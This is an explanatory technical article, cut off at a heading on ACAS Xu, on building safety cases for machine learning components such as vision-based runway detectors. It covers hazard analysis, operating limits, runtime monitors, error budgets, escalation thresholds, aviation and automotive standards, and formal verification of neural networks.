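# Safety arguments for machine learning components: verification, independent checks and runtime escalation

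## Machine learning components, hazards and safety cases

A machine learning (ML) component is a system part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Such components locate runways for landing aircraft, detect pedestrians for cars and mark suspected tumours on medical scans. They all make errors, which in these uses can kill people. Engineers who want to put one into service therefore have to argue, with evidence, that the whole system is safe enough despite the component's errors.

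*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) gives the usual engineering definitions of safety. A system is safety-critical if its failure or malfunction can harm its users, the public or the environment. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is, and a system counts as safe when its risk stays below the level that society tolerates for that use. This definition doesn't require zero risk, but the tolerated level can be very low. The National Academies report gives a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights for commercial jets in 2022, so a person who flew once a day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

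### From a wrong output to an accident

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a camera to work out where an aircraft is during the last few kilometres of an approach. A neural network (a large mathematical function whose settings come from training) first finds known points on the runway, such as its corners, in the camera image. A conventional calculation then finds the aircraft position and orientation that would make those points appear where the network placed them. At low altitude, this calculation becomes sensitive to small errors in the network's placement of the points.

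Suppose the network misidentifies the edge of a taxiway as the edge of the runway. The computed position is then off to one side, the guidance system corrects for a deviation that does not exist, and the aircraft drifts away from the centreline as it descends. That drift is a hazard, meaning a state of the system that can lead to harm. Harm may still be avoided if the pilots look out and take over, or if another instrument shows a different position. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) notes that landings already have several such protections, including two pilots, GPS and the radio beams of the Instrument Landing System. The industry is moving towards single-pilot operation, which removes the second pilot as a protection.

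Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, use the standard engineering terms for this chain. A fault (here, perhaps, too few taxiways in the training images) produces an error, which is an incorrect value inside the system. The error leads to a failure if nothing corrects it in time. A failure can still be safe, as when a faulty train stops.

Safety is a property of the whole system rather than of the model, because many things besides the model determine whether an error leads to harm. The textbook chapter *Safety* borrows an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson about a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases gas at high pressure improves safety more, even if the walls are thinner. Making a runway detector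 more accurate is like thickening the walls. It helps, but the designers still have to decide what the system does when the detector is wrong.

Hazards can also arise without a component error. For example, a detector may mark a runway correctly when the aircraft is cleared to land on the parallel one.

### Why ordinary software assurance does not carry over

Assurance of ordinary aviation software relies on tracing code back to system requirements. System engineers state what the aircraft must do, software engineers derive requirements from those statements, and programmers write code for the requirements and test it against them. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) includes a checklist for DO-178C, a standard for airborne software. The checklist's objectives include making high-level requirements accurate, verifiable and traceable to system requirements.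 An inspector who doubts a piece of code can trace it to the requirement behind it, and code with no such requirement needs an explanation.

The guidelines attach no failure rate to software, an omission that Pai (2025) describes as deliberate in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. They set a numerical limit on how often hardware may fail, whereas software must be developed to a level of rigour that rises with the damage a failure could do.

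A programmer can write "sound the alarm if the descent rate exceeds the limit" because the aircraft measures the descent rate and the manual gives the limit. "Find the runway" does not fit this scheme. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixel values amount to a runway, so training examples take the place of the full specification. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained one detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, and those images were in effect its detailed requirement.

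Such a specification always has gaps, since nobody can collect every possible image. The National Academies committee notes that safety then depends on assuming smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should get an output between their labels. A model can also learn a wrong rule from a training set whose labels are all correct. The committee describes a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

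US and European regulators accept that this is a break with past practice. According to the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), conventional assurance assumes that a designer can explain every aspect of the design. That assumption does not readily extend to a system that learned its task. The FAA's European counterpart, EASA (2026), told a conference of aviation authorities that learned behaviour may be hard to describe fully through the usual flow-down of requirements. EASA is still developing its guidance and published the latest proposed version in June 2026.

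It is tempting to add that learned components behave randomly while ordinary programs do not. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, came close to this when they called ML algorithms fundamentally stochastic and classical ones essentially deterministic. For a model that stops learning before it enters service, Pai's account is more exact. The same image always produces the same output, so if the model is wrong on an image once, it is wrong on that image every time. What varies is which images the aircraft meets. Pai defines the probability of error accordingly:

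$$\Pr(\text{error}) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x)$$

Here $\Pr(x)$ is the probability of receiving input $x$, and $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ is 1 if the model $f$ gives the wrong output for $x$ and 0 if it gives the right one. The error rate therefore depends on both the model and the inputs it receives, so the same detector can have a different error rate at an airport with more haze. For machine learning, Pai expects regulators to ask for both rigorous development, as for software, and a numerical limit, as for hardware.

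### Operating conditions, verifiers and fallbacks

If the error rate depends on the inputs, engineers have to specify which inputs it applies to. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of stated conditions under which the component should work. Dario and colleagues defined one for their runway detector. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway (roughly 150 metres to 5.6 kilometres), on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and no more than 4 degrees to either side, with further limits on roll, pitch and yaw. The runway must have distinctive markings and be fully visible, no other runway can fit the aircraft's position, and it must be daytime with clear weather.

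Only about 64% of the images in the public training set met the written limits on position and orientation, and Dario and colleagues discarded the rest. They also had no weather records for the images, so they could not check that condition automatically. In service, checking for fog may require a camera and a learned model, which can also make errors. A component can also be wrong when conditions are well within its ODD.

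Engineers therefore add verifiers, which are procedures that accept or reject a model, or one of its outputs, with respect to a stated hazard. A verifier can be a mathematical proof, a test suite, a second model that does the same job, a human reviewer, or a monitor, which runs while the system is operating. The monitor that Valentin and colleagues built for their landing camera compares the points that the network found with the known shape of the runway and rejects sets of points that do not fit. They did not want to rely on the network's own estimate of its uncertainty, because a network can be badly wrong on unfamiliar images and still report high confidence.

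Verifiers make two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of hazardous errors that a verifier accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. Suppose a detector processes 10,000 images, makes hazardous errors on 100 and is right on the rest. A verifier that rejects 90 of the 100 errors has a miss rate of 10%. If it also rejects 198 of the 9,900 correct outputs, its false alarm rate is 2%. Even at this low rate, more than two thirds of its rejections (198 of 288) are false alarms. Both rates are needed to judge a verifier, since one that rejects everything has a miss rate of zero.

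Rejecting an output helps only if the system then responds appropriately. Escalation means passing a rejected or low-confidence output to another check, a fallback or a person. A fallback is a simpler function or a safe state that takes over when the system does not use the ML component's output. A train's safe state may be standing still, but an aircraft on approach cannot stop and has to climb away or continue on other instruments. The National Academies committee gives an example of a milder response: a vehicle that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and move closer, which may let it identify the object. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough without training, alerts and a workable way to take over.

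Researchers disagree about how far to trust the component itself and how far to rely on the checks around it. Bloomfield and Rushby argue for trusting it as little as possible. In their view, nobody understands the inner workings of learned models well enough to rule out faults, so simpler systems should guard them, with conventionally engineered ones at the outermost layer. They contrast this with an approach that seeks assurance in the model through careful training, testing and analysis. They acknowledge a weakness in their own position, since a guard for a self-driving car has to perceive the other cars and usually needs ML to do so. The landing camera is an easier case because the shape of a runway is known in advance.

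### The working loop

Conventional safety engineering runs from hazard analysis through design and verification to maintenance. For an ML component the work takes roughly this order:

1. Engineers identify the hazards. They ask how each output could be wrong and what would follow, and they also work backwards from past or imagined accidents to the errors that could cause them. No technique guarantees a complete list.
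2. They set a target for each hazard: the highest rate of the hazard, or of the errors that cause it, that the safety analysis allows. The worse the possible harm, the lower the figure.
3. They choose verifiers and configure them. A stricter threshold on a monitor usually lowers its miss rate and raises its false alarm rate, so somebody has to pick a setting and defend it.
4. They stress-test the verifiers with inputs that ought to trigger a rejection, such as landing images with added fog, blur or sensor noise.
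5. Where a hazard still misses its target, they add an independent check. Independence is the hard part, since two checks with a shared weakness can fail on the same image.
6. They write the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for a given use in a given environment. It breaks the main claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence that a critic can examine.
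7. In operation, the system escalates doubtful outputs or switches to a fallback, as the safety case said it would.
8. Operators collect data from the field, and engineers use it to find novel situations, correct the hazard list and retrain the model.

The last step leads back to the first, and the National Academies committee considers this outer loop necessary wherever a system will encounter new things, such as a type of vehicle that did not exist when training ended. But retraining changes the model, so the old evidence may no longer apply. The trade news site Unmanned Airspace quotes the FAA as saying that data from service can expose deficiencies quickly, but that the need to assure the safety of each update limits how often developers can release one.

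### Why the kind of evidence matters

A proof, a test score and an accident record support different claims. A proof might establish that no small change in brightness can shift the detected runway corners in a particular image by more than a set distance. It covers every such change, including untested ones, but establishes only the stated property. In *Science of Safe AI* (2025), participants in a US National Science Foundation workshop noted that proof methods scale poorly to large systems and often cannot handle properties that concern meaning, such as whether a picture contains a runway.

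A test score gives the share of errors on a sample. Dario and colleagues tested their detector on 2,212 images of 79 runways that were not in its training data. This was a fair test of performance on unfamiliar runways, but not on real camera images, because all the test images were synthetic. A monitor operates during the actual flight, but, as the workshop participants pointed out, it has no correct answer to compare the output with.

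An accident record reflects the whole system, including pilots, weather and maintenance. It is the closest of the three to what passengers care about, but it is available last, after people have been exposed to the risk. Where accidents are rare, it also takes a long time to accumulate enough data to support conclusions.

Regulators ask for more than one kind of evidence. For a novel medical device that uses ML, the US Food and Drug Administration wants an offline evaluation of the model, a clinical trial of the entire product and proof of sound engineering practice, according to *Safety*. A good offline score could not replace the trial, because the offline evaluation involves no doctors or patients.

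## Setting a target and choosing a verifier for each hazard

Expert analysis is the first kind of evidence in a safety argument, because engineers cannot choose a proof, a test or a trial until they know which errors would matter. Specialists list the hazards by reasoning from the design, past accidents and experience, without measuring anything, and then decide how rare each hazard has to be.

### Finding the hazards

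Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a list of components. Analysts ask how each component could fail and trace each failure to its effect on the aircraft. For a camera that guides a landing, one entry might cover the memory that holds the latest image. If the memory keeps supplying an old image, the network outputs an old position, and the guidance steers as if the aircraft were still there. The analysts rate how severe the effect is, how often they expect the cause to occur and how hard the failure is to detect.

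Many teams multiply the three ratings (severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, each from 1 to 10 with 10 the worst) and address the failures with the highest products first. This can rank a minor failure above a fatal one. A failure that is fatal (10), rare (2) and easy to detect (2) scores 40, while a nuisance (3) that is fairly common (4) and fairly hard to detect (4) scores 48. Teams therefore have to review severe failures separately, whatever their product.

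In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed, analysts state the losses they want to prevent, draw the control loops, and note what feedback each command relies on. They ask whether each command would be dangerous if it were missing, given, given at the wrong time, or applied for too long or too short a time. Then they look for scenarios that could cause each dangerous case. For example, "turn left" is dangerous when the aircraft is already on the centreline. The detector could cause that command by mistaking a taxiway for the runway. It could also cause it by correctly finding the parallel runway, because nobody has told the camera system which runway the aircraft is cleared for. An FMEA could easily miss this second scenario because no part has failed.

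Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, trace a hazard to limits that a car can check while driving. Their system parks a car without a driver and must not hit a pedestrian while the car is moving. They start with the hazard that the detector misses an object, then identify the events before and after it, from the presence of the object to the braking and the collision. A fault tree shows how such events combine, with some gates needing all of their inputs to occur and others only one. They then link each event to operating conditions. For example, fog, rain, lighting and sun angle affect detection, while a wet or snowy surface affects braking.

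The last step defines each condition by a numerical range. The worst of five fog classes is visibility below 60 metres, and heavy rain begins at 0.77 centimetres per hour. The car can then check for conditions from the hazard analysis at runtime by comparing its sensor readings with these figures.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also adjusted the limits with a decision tree, a set of if-then rules that software learned from simulated drives. Some of these rules seem backwards. For speeds above about 57 km/h in heavy rain, one pair of rules places visibility up to 2,615 metres inside the ODD and better visibility outside it, assuming the units are those given for fog. This may only reflect which drives were simulated, and an engineer should question it before any car relies on it.

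### From severity to a number

After listing the hazards, developers must decide how rare each one has to be. One approach sets a fixed limit, for instance that a new system must cause no more accidents than the drivers or instruments it replaces. Another requires the risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, meaning developers make every improvement whose cost is not out of proportion to the risk it removes. The second approach alone is not enough for machine learning, because the best available model may still be too unreliable for the job.

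Safety standards express the required rigour as integrity levels.

| Field and standard | Levels, least to most demanding | Basis for the level | Numerical targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry: IEC 61508 | SIL 1 to SIL 4 (safety integrity level) | How much risk the safety function has to remove | For functions in continuous use, dangerous failures per hour below $10^{-5}$ at SIL 1, $10^{-6}$ at SIL 2, $10^{-7}$ at SIL 3 and $10^{-8}$ at SIL 4 |
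| Road vehicles: ISO 26262 | ASIL A to ASIL D (automotive safety integrity level) | Severity of harm, exposure to the situation, and how easily people can control it | For random hardware failures only, below $10^{-7}$ per hour at ASIL B and C and $10^{-8}$ at ASIL D |
| Aviation: ARP4754 and related guidance | DAL E to DAL A (development assurance level) | Severity of the worst effect on the aircraft and the people in it | For system failures, per flight hour: $10^{-3}$ if minor (DAL D), $10^{-5}$ if major (C), $10^{-7}$ if hazardous (B), $10^{-9}$ if catastrophic (A) |

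Level A is the most demanding level in aviation but the least demanding in cars. None of the three schemes sets a failure rate for ordinary software.

Designers then divide the system's target among its parts. For aircraft, regulators accept the process in ARP4761, which the aviation news outlet The Air Current describes as a recommended practice for designing safe aircraft systems. A worked example shows the arithmetic with illustrative figures.

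Suppose a landing camera advises a crew in clear daylight, and the crew also have other instruments. Analysts classify misleading guidance as major, which allows $10^{-5}$ occurrences per flight hour. If an average flight lasts two hours and ends in one approach, the allowance is $2 \times 10^{-5}$ per approach. The designers give half of it to the display and other equipment, which leaves $10^{-5}$ per approach for everything that can go wrong between the camera lens and the reported position. The chance that the crew might notice an error doesn't justify relaxing this figure, because the analysts already assumed an attentive crew when they chose "major" over something worse.

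Where any one of several errors is enough to mislead the crew, their probabilities add up. Where an error misleads the crew only if a verifier also misses it, the error's probability is multiplied by the miss rate:

$$P(\text{misleading guidance}) \approx \sum_i p_i\, m_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that hazardous error $i$ occurs on an approach, and $m_i$ is its verifier's miss rate for that error. If error $i$ has a target $T_i$, its verifier needs a miss rate of at most $T_i / p_i$.

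Setting the target per approach avoids counting each image as a separate chance of error. A three-minute approach at ten images per second produces 1,800 images, but a taxiway that causes an error in one image stays in view for many images in a row, so the errors are not independent.

### Four hazards of a landing camera

Landing aids of this kind have already flown. According to Future Transport-News' *Daedalean concludes joint FAA project on neural network based runway landing guidance*, a Daedalean system detected a runway that was not in its training set from almost 5 km away. One success is encouraging, but it cannot establish a failure rate. The table below lists what a developer might need for four hazards, again with illustrative numbers.

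| Hazard | Target, per approach | Verifier | Settings | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway missed | 1 in 1,000 | Test suite before release; timer in flight | Timer declares the aid unavailable after 2 seconds without a runway, inside 3 nautical miles | Share of whole approaches with a missed runway, at airports absent from the training data |
| Wrong position reported | 5 in 1,000,000 | Monitor that compares the points found with the known runway shape | Reject after three images in a row with a mismatch above 3 pixels | Miss rate on recorded wrong positions; false alarm rate on correct ones |
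| Frozen image | 1 in 1,000,000 | Conventional software that checks time stamps and compares successive images | Reject after three identical or late images | Ordinary requirements-based tests; deliberate freezes at the camera and in memory |
| Conditions outside the ODD | 4 in 1,000,000 | Monitor that compares flight data and weather reports with the ODD limits | Reject beyond any limit, or when reported visibility is below 5 km | How often flights leave the ODD; error rate there; miss rate close to the limits |

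The last three targets add up to the $10^{-5}$ allowance for misleading guidance. A missed runway leaves the crew without the aid but does not mislead them. If analysts class this as minor, the allowance is $2 \times 10^{-3}$ per approach, and the target for missed runways in the table is half of that.

Suppose tests find a wrong position in 1 approach in 2,000. The shape monitor must then miss at most 1% of these errors, since 1% of 1 in 2,000 is 5 in 1,000,000. If the image freezes in 1 approach in 10,000, the freeze check must also miss at most 1%. For the ODD, suppose 1 approach in 100 strays outside the limits and the network gives misleading guidance on 2% of those. Misleading guidance outside the ODD then occurs in 2 approaches in 10,000, so the ODD monitor can miss 2%. The shape monitor may also catch some of these errors, but that is left out of the budget unless there is evidence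 that the two monitors fail independently.

The freeze check needs no machine learning. Random noise in a live sensor makes two identical images very unlikely, so a programmer can write an exact rule. Checking the time stamp alone would not be enough, because a faulty memory might put a new stamp on an old image. The shape monitor, of the type that Valentin and colleagues built, can accept the wrong runway, because a parallel runway of the same dimensions has the right shape. The ODD monitor can read the descent angle from instruments, but an airport's visibility report may be half an hour old.

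The evidence also has to suit the component. Testers of ordinary software measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests run. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. The table therefore requires error rates and miss rates on relevant cases. Testing can directly support the target of 1 in 1,000, but the stricter targets would need an impractical number of trial approaches. This is one reason to measure the error rate and the miss rate separately.

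### Configuring the monitor

The 3-pixel limit in the table comes from a trade-off. Suppose the developer first tries a rule that withdraws the guidance after a single mismatched image:

- A 2-pixel limit misses 0.5% of wrong positions and raises a false alarm on 4% of sound approaches.
- A 3-pixel limit misses 1% and raises a false alarm on 1.5%.
- A 5-pixel limit misses 4% and raises a false alarm on 0.3%.

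The 2-pixel and 3-pixel limits both meet the required miss rate of 1%, and the 3-pixel limit causes fewer false alarms. But a false alarm removes the guidance, just as a missed runway does, and the remaining allowance for losing guidance is only 1 in 1,000. The monitor's false alarm rate of 1.5% is 15 times that. None of the three settings meets both targets, and an engineer who looked at one hazard at a time would not notice this.

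Waiting for three mismatched images in a row may solve the problem. If most false alarms come from single blurred images, while real errors persist, the false alarm rate falls sharply and the miss rate hardly changes. Waiting adds a delay of about 0.3 seconds, during which an aircraft at 70 metres per second travels 21 metres. The developer has to confirm the gain on recorded sequences, because haze could produce long runs of false alarms. If waiting doesn't work, the developer can use a better network, add another check or redesign the system so that losing the aid matters less.

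### When to escalate

Some monitors give a probability that the output is wrong, and designers can then derive the threshold from costs. Let $p$ be that probability, $H$ the average harm from using a wrong output, and $C$ the cost of escalating. Using the output has an expected cost of $pH$. Escalating costs $C$ whether the output was right or wrong. If escalation always resolves the case, no further harm follows, and escalation is cheaper when

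$$pH > C, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C}{H}.$$

Suppose breaking off an approach costs €4,000 in fuel and delay, and acting on a wrong position does €20 million of harm on average. The system should then escalate when the chance that an output is wrong exceeds 4,000 / 20,000,000, or 1 in 5,000. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is €20,000, which is more than the cost of breaking off, so the system should escalate. If it is 1 in 20,000, the expected harm is only €1,000, and the system should use the output.

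Escalation often doesn't resolve the case. A second check can repeat the mistake, and a tired pilot can accept a bad position. If a share $r$ of wrong outputs does harm even after escalation, escalating costs $C + rpH$ and the threshold becomes

$$p > \frac{C}{(1-r)H}.$$

With $r = 0.5$, the threshold doubles to 1 in 2,500. As $r$ approaches 1, escalation stops being worthwhile whatever the probability, and the designers need a better fallback. Breaking off an approach has its own dangers, which should be included in $C$.

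The rule also needs $p$ to be calibrated, meaning that about one in a hundred outputs with a stated 1% chance of error should be wrong. Even then, the rule does not guarantee that the system meets the safety target. Suppose every approach has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a wrong position. This is below the threshold of 1 in 5,000, so the system never escalates, and wrong positions reach the crew twenty times as often as the target of 5 in 1,000,000 permits. The system therefore has to escalate at least often enough to meet the target, and the cost rule should decide only whether to escalate more often than that.

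### What standards and regulators ask for

As of early December 2026, most rules written specifically for learned components are drafts or interim documents. ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), applies to AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains, and it treats inadequate outputs as a source of risk alongside design errors and random hardware faults. An August 2024 ISO draft had clauses on designing thresholds, deriving safety requirements and selecting architectural measures. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, fourteen months after publication.

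ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), applies across industries. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. The landing camera's freeze check belongs to the second group. As a technical report, TR 5469 gives information and sets no requirements, but the first part of its successor, the TS 22440 series, is titled "Requirements". The scope stays the same, according to the British standards body BSI. The series is still in development, and comments on the draft of part 3, a set of examples, closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC records.

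In aviation, SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing a process standard for learned components. Their presentation on the seventh draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describes a first issue limited to models that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze. Applicants still have to carry out a functional hazard assessment, and they cannot use the standard if it calls for a level above DAL C. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the two bodies were then aiming to publish in June 2026. They missed that date, and EUROCAE's page for the working group, *WG-114*, still lists a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting material is due in June 2027.

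The DAL C limit permits the landing camera in the worked example as a daylight aid, because its worst effect is major. If the same network landed the aircraft in fog with no other reference, an error could be catastrophic, so the network would need DAL A. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, report that EASA will also initially exclude learned components at levels A and B. EASA will not accept a lower level for a component merely because it is part of a larger system.

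EASA published its formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and, according to EASA, responds to requirements of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. *Navigating the Runway*, from the trade publisher Halldale, quotes EASA on the main demands: organisations would define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations from them and keep traceable records, and systems could not continue learning in service. Comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will connect the general specifications to particular areas of aviation.

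EASA also publishes a concept paper to give applicants an early view of its expectations. The 2024 edition, Issue 02, covers systems that assist people or work with them, and EASA says in it that the objectives are not yet definitive guidance. Issue 03, proposed in June 2026 and open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026), adds advanced automation (where the human user may be remote or absent), reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and systems that reason from explicit knowledge. According to a blog post, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the draft would let a system with a demonstrated net safety benefit qualify for an assurance level one step lower, though never for the most catastrophic failures. This would give credit for preventing accidents, whereas certification has traditionally considered only the harm a failure could do.

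There is still little guidance on how to derive operating limits from hazards. EASA requires an ODD for the learned component, but *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, notes that developers get no further guidance on how to define one.

The FAA has worked from individual applications instead. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins Aerospace, describe the agency's agreement with the company on a small network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose a function at DAL D so that both sides could work out, at low risk, what evidence was needed. It submitted the operating conditions, a description of the training data and process, and test results. The approved method of compliance is a useful precedent for advisory tools, but it offers little guidance for a system whose output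 steers the aircraft.

### Hazards missing from the list

A hazard that nobody listed gets no target and no verifier, and the budget will still add up without it. A joint report by EASA and Daedalean describes incomplete specification of the operating conditions as one of the most common pitfalls in practical machine learning. Few analysts would list traffic cones as a hazard, but the report describes an aircraft-detection network that labelled one as a helicopter, perhaps because its training images showed a type of helicopter whose rotor sits on a cone-shaped mount.

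But they can list an effect without foreseeing its cause. "Reports an aircraft where there is none" covers cones, birds and smudges on the lens, and a comparison with radar could reject all of them. A component's output can be absent, wrong, late or out of date. There are far fewer of these kinds of failure than there are causes, so a list of effects is easier to check for gaps. It still leaves out cases such as the parallel runway, where the output is correct and the hazard comes from how the rest of the system uses it.

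Using several analysis methods can find hazards that one method alone would miss. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods* (Sulaman, Beer, Felderer and Höst, 2019) applied both methods to the same forward collision avoidance system. The results were broadly similar, but FMEA found more component failures and STPA found more software errors. This is a reason to use both, but it does not show how complete the combined list was, since both methods could have missed the same hazard.

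Analysts can estimate how many hazards they have missed by using the method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, another finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If it found 60% of all hazards, the total is about 30 / 0.6 = 50. The two lists contain 46 different hazards, so about four are missing. This assumes the teams work independently and all hazards are equally easy to find. Teams with the same training tend to overlook the same things, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate of missing hazards too low.

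Designers can also reserve part of the allowance for hazards they have not thought of. The worked budget left no reserve, since its three misleading errors used up the whole $10^{-5}$. No analysis can determine the right reserve, but leaving none amounts to claiming that the list of hazards is complete.

Experience in service can add to the list of hazards later. A hazard that occurs once in 100,000 approaches would turn up about every two years for an airline that flies 50,000 approaches a year, but somebody would have to recognise it. The monitors may not detect it, because no one designed them for that hazard. Crew reports can help reveal it, and engineers can compare the camera's recorded positions with GPS after each flight to find disagreements that no monitor flagged in the air.

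## Mathematical proof about a network's behaviour

For some hazards, engineers can prove that a network never makes the relevant error on a defined set of inputs. Because the proof covers every input in the set, including untested ones, it can support safety targets that are too strict to demonstrate by testing. The engineers first have to define the set and the error mathematically, which is often the hardest part when the inputs are images.

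### The statement to prove

A network is a function $f$ that turns an input $x$, such as the pixel values of an image, into an output. Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, express the task as checking the following statement:

$$x \in X \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \in Y$$

In words, every input in the set $X$ gives an output in the set $Y$. For the landing camera, $X$ could contain every image in which each pixel differs in brightness by at most 1% from the same pixel in a given photograph. $Y$ could contain every output that places each runway corner within 3 pixels of its true position. Luo and Liu proved similar properties for a network that locates key points on a parked aircraft. They set a joint limit on the errors of all the points, because later calculations use the points together. Their proofs succeeded under strict limits where point-by-point checks failed.

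If the network is correct on all of $X$, errors can come only from inputs outside it:

$$\Pr(\text{error}) \le \Pr(x \notin X)$$

The engineer then has to estimate how often inputs fall outside $X$. This is feasible if $X$ is a range of speeds and distances, but much harder if it is a set of images.

A proof tool is sound if it reports a proof only when the property holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it can always determine whether the property holds. A sound tool therefore has a miss rate of zero for the stated property. An incomplete tool can raise false alarms because it may fail to prove a property that holds.

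### Working out the bounds by hand

Many tools start by calculating how large or small the value of each neuron can become. A network with two inputs and three neurons is enough to show the method. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let the network calculate the contrast between them:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

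The function $\max(0, z)$, known as a ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose we want to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.2.

Interval bound propagation carries a range for each value through the network, layer by layer. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, and $h_1$ lies between 0 and 1. The same holds for $h_2$. Adding the two ranges puts $y$ between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.2, the method has neither proved the 1.2 limit nor found an error. The true maximum is 1, because $h_1$ and $h_2$ can't both be positive at once. The interval method misses this because it treats the two neurons as unrelated.

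Branch-and-bound splits the input region into parts and repeats the calculation on each:

| Input region | Highest $h_1$ | Highest $h_2$ | Upper bound on $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $x_1 \le 0.5$ | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| $x_1 \ge 0.5$ | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| $x_1 \le 0.5$, $x_2 \le 0.5$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $x_1 \le 0.5$, $x_2 \ge 0.5$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_1 \ge 0.5$, $x_2 \le 0.5$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
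| $x_1 \ge 0.5$, $x_2 \ge 0.5$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Splitting on both inputs gives four regions, each with a bound of 1. These regions cover every possible input, so the property holds. Splitting on $x_1$ alone isn't enough to prove it. A tool splits only the regions it hasn't yet proved, and it stops if it finds a counterexample (an input that breaks the property).

Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. The difference $z = x_1 - x_2$ lies between −1 and 1. On that range, $\max(0, z)$ never exceeds the line $(z+1)/2$, and $\max(0, -z)$ never exceeds the line $(1-z)/2$. Adding the two bounds cancels $z$ and gives $y \le 1$ without any split. The best tools combine such linear bounds with branch-and-bound.

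Tools can also split on the neurons, treating each ReLU as either passing its input or returning zero. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to $2^{300}$ combinations, far too many to check one by one. This count does not rule out a fast method that works for all ReLU networks, but nobody knows whether one exists. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, so such a method would also give fast methods for every other problem in NP.

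### What the settings change

The engineer chooses the input region, the size of the perturbation, the method and the time limit, so calling a network "verified" means little unless these are stated. A proof for a region around a single photograph covers only that photograph and its near copies, while a proof for all the distances and speeds in the operational design domain (ODD) can cover the whole intended use.

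A proof applies only to a stated range of perturbations, and a wider range makes it more useful but harder to obtain. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) simulated turning a camera sideways to test a network that reads handwritten digits. They could prove that the answer stayed correct for 76% of the images when the camera turned by up to 1 degree. The share fell to 57% for turns of up to 3 degrees, 25% for up to 5 degrees, and zero for up to 10 degrees.

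The time limit determines how many cases remain undecided. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give figures for a network that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes. It classified 83.5% of the test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, a complete tool proved that changing each pixel by up to 2/255 of the brightness range could not make the answer wrong. For another 6.6%, the tool ran out of time after 1,000 seconds. The other correctly classified images, about 11% of the test set, each had a slightly altered copy that the network got wrong. A safety argument has to count the undecided images as unproved, although some of them may well have no such copy.

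An incomplete method is faster, but it leaves more cases undecided. The 2026 competition included a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and calculates linear bounds without branching. It proved 544 properties, while the winner, which does branch, proved 1,982. Not all of the gap is due to branching, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and entered fewer benchmarks.

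### ACAS Xu, from ten properties to a complete comparison

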